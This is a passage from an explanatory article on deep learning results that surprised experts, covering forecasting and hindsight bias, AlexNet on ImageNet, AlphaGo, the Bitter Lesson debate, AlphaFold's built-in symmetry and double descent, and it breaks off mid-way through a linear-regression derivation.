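# Deep learning results that surprised experts

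## What a surprising result is and how surprise can be shown

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It underlies current systems for recognizing images, translating text, predicting protein shapes and holding conversations. Several findings that shaped the field went against what most people working in it expected, and some ideas they expected to succeed achieved little.

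In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and his colleagues commissioned forecasters to predict how well programs would do on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving. Progress was much faster than the forecasters predicted, as Steinhardt reported in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (2022). Because the forecasters recorded their predictions beforehand, readers can compare them with the results and see that the progress was surprising. Most of the famous surprises in deep learning have no such record. Some people say afterwards that a result astonished everyone, and others say that it was obvious all along, but both claims need evidence.

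### The basic vocabulary

A neural network takes in numbers that represent an image or a piece of text, multiplies and adds them in many successive layers, and outputs numbers that represent an answer. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds, and a large language model has billions of them or more. A program, not a person, sets them during training. It runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and slightly changes every parameter in the direction that would have reduced the error. Then it repeats this with many more examples.

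Loss is the number that training reduces. A language model is a network that continues text by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how bad those predictions are. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the usual loss for that token is −ln p. That is 0 when p is 100%, about 0.7 when p is 50%, and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

Researchers hold some examples back from training to test the network on. Training error is a model's error on the examples it learned from, and test error is its error on examples it has not seen. A network that does well on unseen examples generalizes. A network can also get every training example right but do badly on new ones because it has fitted the noise in the training examples too, which is called overfitting. The problem is much older than deep learning. In *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*,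 an essay on drawing lessons from history, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compares an overfitted theory to a suit cut so closely to one person in one pose that it fits nobody else, and no longer fits its owner once he breathes out.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Language model training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as answering questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes the well-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. A benchmark, such as MATH, is a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method, so that people can compare models, including those from different years. Benchmarks matter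 for the study of surprise because forecasters can predict an exact score and later compare it with the actual result.

### What makes a result surprising

A result is surprising if informed people gave it, or would have given it, a low probability before they saw it. The formula that scores a language model's next-token predictions can also score a person's predictions about an experiment. Someone who gave the actual outcome a 1% chance scores far worse than someone who gave it 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hindsight bias* applies this rule to beliefs in general. Under this rule, a model of the world is judged by the probability it assigned to what happened, so predictions have to be written down before the result is known.

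The probability below which a result counts as a surprise is a choice, perhaps 10% or 5%, and the number of surprises depends on it. If a forecaster gave one result a 5% chance and it happened, that is only weak evidence of bad forecasting, since results given a 5% chance by a good forecaster should happen about one time in twenty.

The probability experts assign to a result depends on when they are asked. A result that seemed unlikely three years in advance may seem likely three months in advance, after an intermediate experiment has provided evidence for it. A claim that a result surprised the field is therefore incomplete without the date when experts considered it unlikely.

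A result's probability also depends on how precisely the result is described. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a program's score on a benchmark could be any whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. She gives each score a probability of 1%, yet no exact score would surprise her in itself. A score can surprise her if it falls beyond a threshold that she or somebody else set beforehand. Fischhoff's *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* gives an example from the statistician Persi Diaconis, who investigated claims of extrasensory perception. Diaconis thought that one star performer owed much of their success to never specifying in advance which result would count as surprising. Some coincidence is far more likely than any particular one. If an experimenter looks at twenty independent measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking odd by luck alone, the chance that at least one looks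 odd is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A modern training run produces a great many measurements, so an oddity that somebody picks out afterwards is weaker evidence of a surprise than it looks.

A result can surprise people by its existence, direction, size or date. They may not have thought that the effect exists, as with a network that memorizes its training examples and only long afterwards begins to generalize. They may have expected the opposite direction, such as test error rising where it fell. They may have had the direction right but the size wrong. Few people doubted that larger models would do better than small ones, but they disagreed about how much. They may also have been wrong about the date. For example, a person can be quite sure that a program will one day beat the best Go players and still be wrong by a decade about when. One result can be surprising in several of these ways,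 though a single observer may be surprised only by its date.

### Whose expectations count

"Experts" covers at least three groups. Practitioners build and train networks, and their expectations come largely from what has worked for them. Theorists try to prove what a learning method can and cannot do. Forecasters estimate the probability that something will happen by a given date and track their accuracy. Many of them have never trained a network, though they may know a lot about how fast technologies tend to move.

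The same result can surprise one of these groups and not another. If a theorem seems to imply that large networks must overfit, a theorist will be surprised when they don't, but an engineer who has trained large networks for years may not be. The engineer may be astonished by a benchmark score that a forecaster had predicted by extending a trend line. A forecaster can also predict the score correctly without knowing which method will achieve it, which is what an engineer would most like to know.

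Agreement among many experts is also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Fischhoff, writing about surprise attacks in war, notes that a whole group of decision makers often shares the same misconceptions, and that separate teams of analysts who share a misconception add little but redundancy. Machine-learning researchers read many of the same papers and teach from many of the same textbooks, so if a hundred of them expect the same wrong result, their errors may not be independent.

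### Evidence that a result was surprising

Evidence of surprise comes in several grades, and what separates them is mostly how much chance the outcome has had to colour the record. From strongest to weakest:

1. Dated forecasts. Somebody writes down a prediction, with a date and preferably a probability, before the result is known, and anyone can compare the two later.
2. Surveys taken before a result was released. Researchers describe an experiment to people who have not seen how it came out, and ask what they expect. This can reach many people at once. But the experiment may already have leaked, and the wording of the question can give away which answer is the interesting one.
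3. Published theory that implied the opposite. The date is on the title page, so hindsight cannot touch it. What the page does not show is how firmly anyone believed that the theory's assumptions held for real networks.
4. Public doubts on record, such as a sceptical essay, a hostile referee's report or a remark in a recorded debate. They are real and they have dates, but they seldom come with a number, and doubters speak up of their own accord while people with no strong view keep quiet.
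5. Memories reported afterwards, in interviews, lectures and histories of the field.

The best evidence is not equally available for every kind of surprise. A forecast needs a question, and nobody asks for the probability of an effect that nobody has imagined. Dated forecasts therefore bear mostly on sizes and dates. For surprises about whether an effect exists, and often for surprises about its direction, the evidence tends to be theory, doubts and memories, and the "would have given" in the definition has to carry the weight. (How cases come to notice in the first place is a further difficulty, because people retell the startling results and forget the dull ones, which distorts any count.)

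### Hindsight bias

Memories rank last as evidence of surprise because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was. Roese and Vohs, in their review *Hindsight bias* (2012), describe it as an inability to recapture the uncertainty people felt before an event, and count more than 800 scholarly papers that had featured it. Someone who sees a large network generalize well should think better of large networks, but hindsight bias can lead them to believe they already did.

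In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, first published in 1975, Fischhoff found that people who read that a historical episode had ended in a certain way judged that ending to have been more likely, whether or not the report was true. They were largely unaware that the report had influenced their judgment. Hindsight also affects people's memory of their own predictions. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked people to recall the probabilities they had given to future events. The recalled probabilities were higher when people believed the event had since occurred.

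*On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) reports three experiments on how people judge scientific results, rather than historical episodes, in hindsight. Participants read how researchers had set up several studies. The hindsight group also read what each study had found, while the foresight group considered the findings only as possibilities. Everyone then judged how surprising a given finding was, or would be, and how likely a repeat of the study was to give the same result. The hindsight group found the results less surprising and thought them more likely to replicate. The difference between the groups shrank but did not disappear when hindsight participants had to explain how the study could have come out the opposite way.

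They worried that an observer who finds a result highly predictable might conclude that the study was a waste of money because everyone already knew the answer. That conclusion doesn't follow if the result feels predictable because the observer has heard the answer, and people who trust the feeling will overestimate how many experiments are unnecessary.

Attempts to replicate the effect have had mixed results. FORRT's public register of replications lists one attempt for the 1977 paper, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, and it succeeded. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the first of the paper's three experiments with 608 people and found a moderate average difference of 0.40 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person in the hindsight group sits at about the 66th percentile of the foresight group. For the 1975 experiments with historical episodes,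 reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, the register lists one success and two failures.

Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, used a design close to that of Slovic and Fischhoff but found little evidence that knowing a result makes it less surprising. They gave descriptions of four psychological studies, one of them on television and language delay in children, to 112 online workers and then to 166 psychology students. Some participants had to explain a finding without knowing that it was the real one, some learned that it was, and some also received an explanation. Among the online workers, those who did not know the outcome reported the most surprise on all four studies, but the difference was statistically significant for only one. Among the students, surprise did not differ reliably between the groups.

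Two features of the design make this less damaging than it sounds. The groups were small, with roughly 37 people each in one experiment and 55 in the other, so a single comparison would miss an effect of 0.40 standard deviations about half the time. Every participant also had to explain how the study might have come out differently before rating it. A similar exercise had weakened the bias in 1977, and Munnich and colleagues suspect that it did so again.

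Explanations may also make a result seem less surprising. Munnich and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Wong in which people read about twelve studies of teaching methods, sometimes with the real outcome and sometimes with its opposite. An explanation made the stated outcome seem more obvious. People today are likely to learn of a deep learning result from a textbook or blog post that also explains it, and much of their feeling that the result was inevitable may come from the explanation.

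Hindsight can also make an outcome seem less predictable. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable and less inevitable after learning them than they had before, yet they remembered their expectations as closer to what happened than they had been. A researcher could therefore honestly call a result a shock and still misremember having half expected it, so memories of surprise need checking as much as memories of foresight.

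Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might have some. His older essay recommends arguing that the outcome was not inevitable, then going back to documents from the time, such as the messages that reached the command at Pearl Harbor before the attack. For deep learning, the nearest equivalents are old preprints, referee reports and forecasts.

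Preregistration may not protect scientists from hindsight bias. Many scientists now file their hypotheses and methods before collecting data, and one argument for doing so is that it keeps them from later misremembering what they expected. *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, by Blank, Bernstein and colleagues, tested that argument and found no link. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports that among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, the correlation between having preregistered and finding one's results expected was −0.01. The presenters rated their own results after the fact, so the correlation cannot show how much any of them had foreseen. A dated forecast avoids this problem because other people can read what was predicted without relying on the forecaster's memory.

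## Learned features overtaking hand-built ones, from image recognition to Go and proteins

For decades, researchers who wanted a program to recognize dogs in photographs first decided which properties of an image it should measure. A deep learning program learns what to measure during training. In 2012 a learned system won computer vision's main contest by so much that most of the field changed its methods within two years. In the board game Go, a program that had learned partly from human games beat a top professional in 2016, and a successor that never saw a human game was stronger still. Protein structure is a less clear example, because the system that made the breakthrough contained a great deal of human knowledge.

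### ImageNet in 2012

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs, which online workers labelled for a team led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. A yearly contest from 2010 to 2017 used about 1.2 million of them, in 1,000 categories, for training. A program could name five categories for each test photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of test photographs for which all five were wrong. Random guessing would give a top-5 error of 99.5%.

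*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), a review by the contest's organizers, describes the early entries. A typical strong program took many small patches of a photograph and summarized each with a recipe such as SIFT, which records the directions in which brightness changes across the patch. It then combined the summaries into one long list of numbers, often a Fisher vector, which records how the photograph's patches differ from typical ones. Finally, a linear classifier multiplied each number by a weight, added up the results for each category and picked the categories with the highest totals. People had designed the earlier steps, and the labels of the training photographs affected only the weights in the last one. If SIFT discarded a detail that distinguishes two breeds of dog, training on more labelled photographs of dogs could not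 recover it.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, let training set the weights in every layer of their network, now known as AlexNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how the network passed raw pixel values through eight layers with 60 million weights. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that each slides the same small filters over the whole image, so a filter can detect the same pattern anywhere in it. Training took five to six days on two graphics chips (GPUs) made for video games. A simpler formula for each unit's output, max(0, x), made training several times faster than the customary S-shaped curve did. To limit overfitting, the team trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs and used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each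 training step. After training, many first-layer filters responded to edges at particular angles, as earlier hand-designed detectors did, or to blobs of colour.

| Year | Entry | Main method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | deep network | 16.4% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | hand-designed features | 26.2% |
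| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | deep network | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (winner) | deep network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (winner) | deep network | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet (winner) | deep network | 2.25% |

The figures up to 2014 come from the organizers' review and the later ones from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained person's error at about 5%. The fair figure to compare with the runner-up is AlexNet's 16.4% error, from five networks averaged together. A single network's error was 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's. The 15.3% given in many accounts comes from an entry that used extra training photographs.

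AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* compares AlexNet's improvement with the earlier trend. The best error fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet's was 9.4 points below the best of 2011. At the old rate, that improvement would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of schedule. A trend fitted to the logarithm of the error puts it four years ahead, and a trend fitted to the reciprocal of the error puts it six years ahead. None of these trends deserves much trust, because they rest on only two earlier contests, but all of them put AlexNet years ahead rather than decades.

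Most of the recorded doubts are recollections. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of their paper, the Toronto team recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They also say that most vision researchers assumed a network would never learn to classify objects in natural images from labelled examples alone. In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li recalls that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as a "dusty artifact encased in glass", and that a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken her idea of a huge dataset much too far. These accounts date from years after the result, and the Toronto team, having won the argument, may remember the opposition as firmer than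 it was.

What researchers entered in the contest is better evidence. Of the six teams that Russakovsky and colleagues list for 2012, only Toronto's entered a large deep network, while in 2013 the vast majority of entries used one. People who wanted to win chose, almost to a team, the approach that was about to lose by ten points. (Habit and a lack of suitable graphics chips may explain part of that choice.)

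Researchers who already worked on neural networks had less reason to be surprised. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, by the neural-network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, points out that convolutional networks running on graphics chips had already reached superhuman accuracy on a visual recognition task in 2011. LeCun's networks had once read more than 10% of the cheques deposited in the United States. Understanding AI notes that a network he described in 1998 resembled AlexNet in design but had only 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many. Most vision researchers were surprised that a general method had beaten features they had refined for years, while LeCun or Hinton could be surprised only by the size of the improvement and when it came. The Toronto team expected a further gain from unsupervised pretraining, which they had left out for simplicity.

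Learned features took over some tasks later than others. In the 2013 contest for locating every object in a picture and drawing a box around it, the winning team, from the University of Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results. A year later, almost all teams built their entries on convolutional networks, and the best precision on that task nearly doubled.

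### Go

In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround territory. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by searching through enormous numbers of possible move sequences. Go offers far more legal moves at each turn than chess, and programmers had no good formula for judging who was ahead in an unfinished game.

In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a machine might beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", though he said he disliked making predictions. Seventeen months later AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. In March 2016 AlphaGo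 beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

Others had expected superhuman Go programs sooner. Just before the Lee match, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reviewed the forecasts in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* and objected that talk of a ten-year leap rested on a few hand-picked opinions. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in program strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year off. Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most.

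This evidence also has weaknesses. Brundage reported Bowling's answer from memory, after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Yamashita's forecast has a date, but progress slowed after he made it, and he would probably have named a later year if he had redone the calculation in 2014. Extrapolation also didn't reliably produce the right answer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended a similar trend in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* and estimated about a decade, the same as Coulom.

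Most of the slow forecasts assumed that Go programming would remain a small-scale effort. Crazy Stone ran on a few dozen processors and no graphics chips. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, and a team of 15 to 20 people built it. Brundage observes that hardware alone moved AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000, and that a version with a single graphics chip would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. A player rated 800 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 99%. The surprise was therefore mainly about the date, and much of the error came from failing to foresee that a rich company would make the attempt. Some game-AI experts had agreed, at a gathering about a year before, that a concerted effort by Google or a similar organization could speed up progress.

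Brundage also made a forecast before the match. He extrapolated from DeepMind's measurements of how AlphaGo's rating rose with more graphics chips, allowed for the match's longer thinking time, and estimated a rating of about 3500, close to Lee's. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning, and it won the match within a week.

It was less clear how much AlphaGo depended on human knowledge. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves, another estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. DeepMind first trained the move network on a large collection of human games, then had the program improve by playing itself. The search also used some hand-built features. Brundage thought it was too soon to say whether self-play alone would be enough.

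AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* records that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and the rules of the game and learned only by playing itself. DeepMind reported that it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Its score of 89 to 11 against another version, AlphaGo Master, is more informative, because Master used the same learning and search methods but had begun with human games and kept the hand-made features. Two months later, AlphaZero learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and lost none, though critics objected to the settings Stockfish had played under. Programs had already beaten champions, so the new surprise was that they could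 learn without human games, which had looked necessary as a starting point.

### "The Bitter Lesson" and the reply to it

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, turned cases like these into a general argument. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives it four premises:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it is satisfying to the researcher.
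3. In the long run it plateaus, and it even inhibits further progress.
4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton's argument rests on the claim that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially while most researchers plan as if it were fixed. He concludes that people should build in only general methods for discovering structure and leave out what they have already discovered, including what they know about space, objects and symmetries.

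AlphaGo Zero supports the argument about as well as a single case can. ImageNet supports most of it. The best hand-designed entry had an error of 25.8% in 2011 and 26.2% in 2012, which looks like the plateau described in the third premise. But most of the people who might have improved such entries then stopped trying, so nobody knows how low the error could have gone. The "always" in the second premise is too strong, since LeCun's learned networks were reading cheques commercially in the 1990s. Chess is a less clear case than Sutton suggests. He counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human understanding, but Brundage points to the considerable chess expertise that went into it.

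Computation also needed data. In their 2017 epilogue, the Toronto team call Li's labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". A larger limitation of Sutton's argument is that it covers the direction of progress but not its timing, which the experts on Go had mostly been arguing about. Someone who had accepted it in 1990 would have been right to back neural networks for vision, but would have had to wait 22 years.

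The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson* (2019), six days after Sutton's essay. He argues that human knowledge had moved to a different part of the work rather than disappeared. People designed convolution so that a network treats an object as the same wherever it appears in the frame. They also choose the architecture and training schedule, and put their knowledge into the labels. His example is colour constancy, the ability to see a red sign as red in any light. A network without it mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Enough training images could teach a network colour constancy, but in Brooks's view supplying them would be just as much a way of building in knowledge. He also considers the data and power that networks need, which Sutton leaves out. A person may need only a handful of examples where a network needs millions, and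 a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for the human brain.

This is an accurate description of AlexNet, and the Toronto team wrote much the same in 2012. They reasoned that the network needed prior knowledge because even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, and that convolution supplied "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images". Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain invariances, which is hard to reconcile with his advice to leave out symmetries.

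It still matters whether people put their knowledge into labels or features, because thousands of people with no training in computer vision can label photographs, while improving SIFT takes an expert with a good idea. Li's team hired workers online to do the labeling and finished in two years a job they had expected to take 18. Brooks's description has held up better than his prediction that making a network learn what convolution provides would multiply the computation by many orders of magnitude. Since 2020, researchers have trained vision transformers, which have no convolutional layers. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but matched or beat them after training on hundreds of millions of images, without such a large increase in computation.

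### Proteins and built-in symmetry

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and biologists had tried for half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so in 2020 with an accuracy that often approached that of laboratory measurement. It was a deep network, but one full of biology and geometry. It compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch in the folded shape tend to change together over evolution. It kept a table of relations between every pair of amino acids and updated the table three at a time, since the distances from A to B and from B to C limit the distance from A to C. And the part that produced the final shape was equivariant, meaning that if someone rotates its input, the output rotates in exactly the same way. (An invariant network gives an unchanged output.)

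AlphaFold 2 therefore fits the third premise of "The Bitter Lesson" badly, because built-in knowledge produced the breakthrough. This knowledge probably mattered so much because data was scarce. Laboratories had measured only about 170,000 protein structures, often with months of work on each, and cheaper computation does not speed up that work. Experts were surprised that such accuracy arrived so soon, but much less surprised that a system rich in structural knowledge had achieved it.

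AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, moved partway toward Sutton's position. It still used evolutionary relatives and the table of pairs, but it dropped the equivariant design and generated atom positions directly, starting from random noise. DeepMind instead trained the network on structures in random orientations. The training data also included an earlier AlphaFold's predicted structures, so the new model learned from data some of the knowledge built into the old architecture, much as Brooks would have expected.

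*How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes AlphaFold 3 as the most notable example of a wider move away from equivariant architectures and lists several successors, including TransIP, Zatom-1 and TABASCO. All of them use transformers, the type of network behind current language models, for tasks such as generating molecules and materials or predicting the forces between atoms. Their designers rely on data augmentation, which means training on rotated or otherwise altered copies of the examples. With plenty of data, this performs about as well as an equivariant architecture, with simpler code and less computation. However, these tasks involve only a few kinds of symmetry, including the angle-preserving kind that the paper shows transformers learn efficiently, so the models' success doesn't show that a network would learn every symmetry as easily.

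Augmentation changes a network's internal activity. *SEIS* (2026) measures how invariant or equivariant that activity is in image networks when the picture is shifted, rotated or stretched. In one network, which compresses an image and then builds a spatial output from the compressed version, augmentation raised the invariance score at the network's narrowest point from about 0.09 to 0.18. The equivariance score in an early layer of the second half rose from 0.44 to 0.63. Training gave the network some of the symmetry, but only approximately, whereas an equivariant architecture has it exactly and before training starts.

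*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested in a controlled experiment whether building symmetry into a model still helps as computation grows. It compared equivariant and ordinary transformers trained to model interactions between rigid bodies, varying model size, training length and the amount of data. The equivariant models learned more from the same number of examples, but data augmentation closed that gap when the ordinary models made enough passes through the data. Performance improved with compute along a power law, and the equivariant models did better at every compute budget tested.

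If models with built-in knowledge always plateau, the ordinary models should eventually overtake them. They did not within the range of the experiment, though they might with a larger compute budget. The result also seems to conflict with molecule designers' reports that ordinary models need less computing, but the tasks differ, and an equivariant network can need fewer arithmetic operations and still run slowly on chips built for ordinary networks. Brehmer and colleagues also found that the best split of a compute budget between model size and training time differs between the two kinds of network. Training both with the same recipe will therefore handicap one of them, and an experimenter may mistake the effect of a poorly chosen training schedule for evidence about built-in symmetry.

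## Double descent, where error rises and then falls again as models grow

Statistics courses have long taught that a model can be too large for its data. Suppose someone fits a curve to twenty noisy measurements. A straight line may be too simple to follow the real pattern. A polynomial with twenty coefficients can pass through every point, but it overfits, swinging wildly between them. The best curve should be more complex than the line and less complex than this polynomial.

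The usual explanation divides a model's expected test error into bias, variance and noise that no model could predict. Bias is the error that would remain if someone trained the model on many different samples and averaged its predictions. Variance is the extra error due to each sample producing a different fit. Larger models tend to have less bias and more variance. According to the bias-variance trade-off, test error should therefore follow a U-shaped curve as models grow, falling and then rising as they overfit. The division is a mathematical identity, but the U shape also depends on the assumption that variance keeps rising with size.

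In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a standard textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, as saying that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and they describe this view as still widely accepted. Yet people who built neural networks had been ignoring it for years. AlexNet, for example, had 50 weights for every training photograph when it won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

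### Networks that memorized random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network large enough to memorize random labels can still classify most new photographs correctly when trained on true labels. The researchers used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and a network with about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per training photograph. Trained on the true labels, the network correctly classified all of the training photographs and 85.75% of the test photographs. The researchers then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% accuracy on the training photographs, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve.

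Zhang and colleagues expected training to fail, or at least slow substantially, on random labels, which have no relation to the images. "To our surprise", they write, it hardly changed. Training took longer by only a small constant factor, and they did not have to adjust any settings. A larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on more than a million ImageNet photographs. Networks could even memorize labels attached to images of pure noise.

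The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, number of parameters and training program, so these things alone cannot explain why training and test accuracy differed by 14 percentage points in one run and by 90 in the other, which used random labels. This rules out explanations based on some of the best-known measures in learning theory. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. This class fitted them almost perfectly, so a guarantee based on its Rademacher complexity gives no useful bound on test error. Assuming that training only ever reaches a small set of simple functions within the class does not solve the problem. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that such a set could not have fitted the random labels, so training error would have been high.

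Another possible explanation was regularization, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. With weight decay and data augmentation, test accuracy on the true labels was 89.05%, and removing both lowered it by only about three points. The architecture mattered much more. A plain network with three fully connected hidden layers and a similar number of parameters also fitted the training set perfectly, but reached only 52% on the test photographs. A network that fitted its training set perfectly could therefore generalize well, but did not always do so.

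Specialists already knew part of this. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle of networks with more parameters than examples to work by Bartlett in 1996 and Neyshabur and colleagues in 2014, and credits Zhang and colleagues with sharpening it. The new and startling finding was that ordinary networks memorized nonsense so easily.

### The second descent

Zhang and colleagues compared labels at a fixed network size, while Belkin and colleagues varied the size and followed test error past the interpolation threshold, the size at which training error first reaches zero. Their simplest model was a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer, so training set only the weights that combined that layer's outputs, called features. When they trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits, test error first fell and then rose, as textbooks predict, until the model had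 10,000 features and could not classify digits at all. With more features the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum. Belkin and colleagues named the whole curve double descent. They also found it with photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts, and saw a similar curve in random forests, which average many decision trees.

One proposed explanation for the peak in error at the threshold is that a model that can only just fit the data has only one way to do so. A larger model can fit the same data in many ways, and common training methods tend to pick one with small weights, which usually means a smoother function. In one demonstration, increasing the number of random features used to fit ten points from 40 to 4,000 reduced the suitably scaled size of the coefficient vector from about 695 to 159 and made the curve between the points visibly smoother.

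For ordinary networks with every layer trained, Belkin and colleagues expected the threshold to come when the number of parameters was near the number of training examples times the number of categories. When they trained a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 images of digits, which fall into ten categories, its error did peak near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. The same rule puts ImageNet's threshold at around a billion parameters, but a network with only about 24 million fitted 95.2% of Zhang and colleagues' random ImageNet labels. Parameter count alone is evidently a poor guide to where the peak will be.

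In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which a training procedure gets its average training error down to about zero. It depends on the architecture, the labels and the length of training. They conjectured that increasing this complexity can raise test error when it is close to the number of training examples, but that any change that increases it should reduce test error when it is well below or well above that number. They acknowledged that the conjecture is imprecise, because they had no principled definition of "about zero" and could not say how wide the region between "well below" and "well above" should be. A missing peak in test error would therefore not clearly refute it.

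In experiments much closer to practice, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNets (the type of network that won the ImageNet contest in 2015) of many widths on CIFAR-10, after giving 15% of the training photographs a wrong label. Test error fell, rose and fell again as the networks widened. Without this label noise, the CIFAR-10 curve had a plateau instead of a peak. But the peak appeared without added noise on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and in transformers trained to translate. Noise also moved the peak toward larger networks, because wrong labels are harder to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports the same two effects of noise, and adds that a peak at the threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning. Nakkiran and colleagues regard label noise as a stand-in for anything that makes a task hard for the model to represent.

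Longer training can also take a network past the threshold. With 20% of labels wrong, a large network's test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again. Test error for a medium-sized network that could barely reach zero training error followed the classical U, so stopping early worked best for it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no second descent over training time in any of the noise-free settings they checked.

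The strangest result was that transformers of certain sizes did worse on test data when trained on 18,000 translation examples than when trained on 4,000. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the extra data moved the peak in test error to larger model sizes, and transformers that had been well past the peak were now close to it. The extra data still helped much smaller and much larger models.

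Early stopping, or halting training when error on held-out examples stops improving, often removed double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise, where the peak in error remained even when they stopped training at the best time. They never saw adding data increase error when they stopped at the best time.

### The same curve in linear regression

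Linear regression is simple enough to show exactly where the peak comes from. It predicts a number by multiplying each of p features by a coefficient and adding the results. Suppose that n training examples follow such a rule, plus random noise with variance s², and that the features are isotropic, meaning uncorrelated with equal variance, here 1. Let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which measures signal strength, and let g = p/n. The excess test error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the noise-free answer.

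With fewer features than examples, ordinary least squares has one solution. It is right on average, so all of its excess error comes from noise in the training examples. If the features follow a bell curve, this error averages s²·p/(n−p−1). For large n and p that becomes

s²·g/(1−g), for g below 1.

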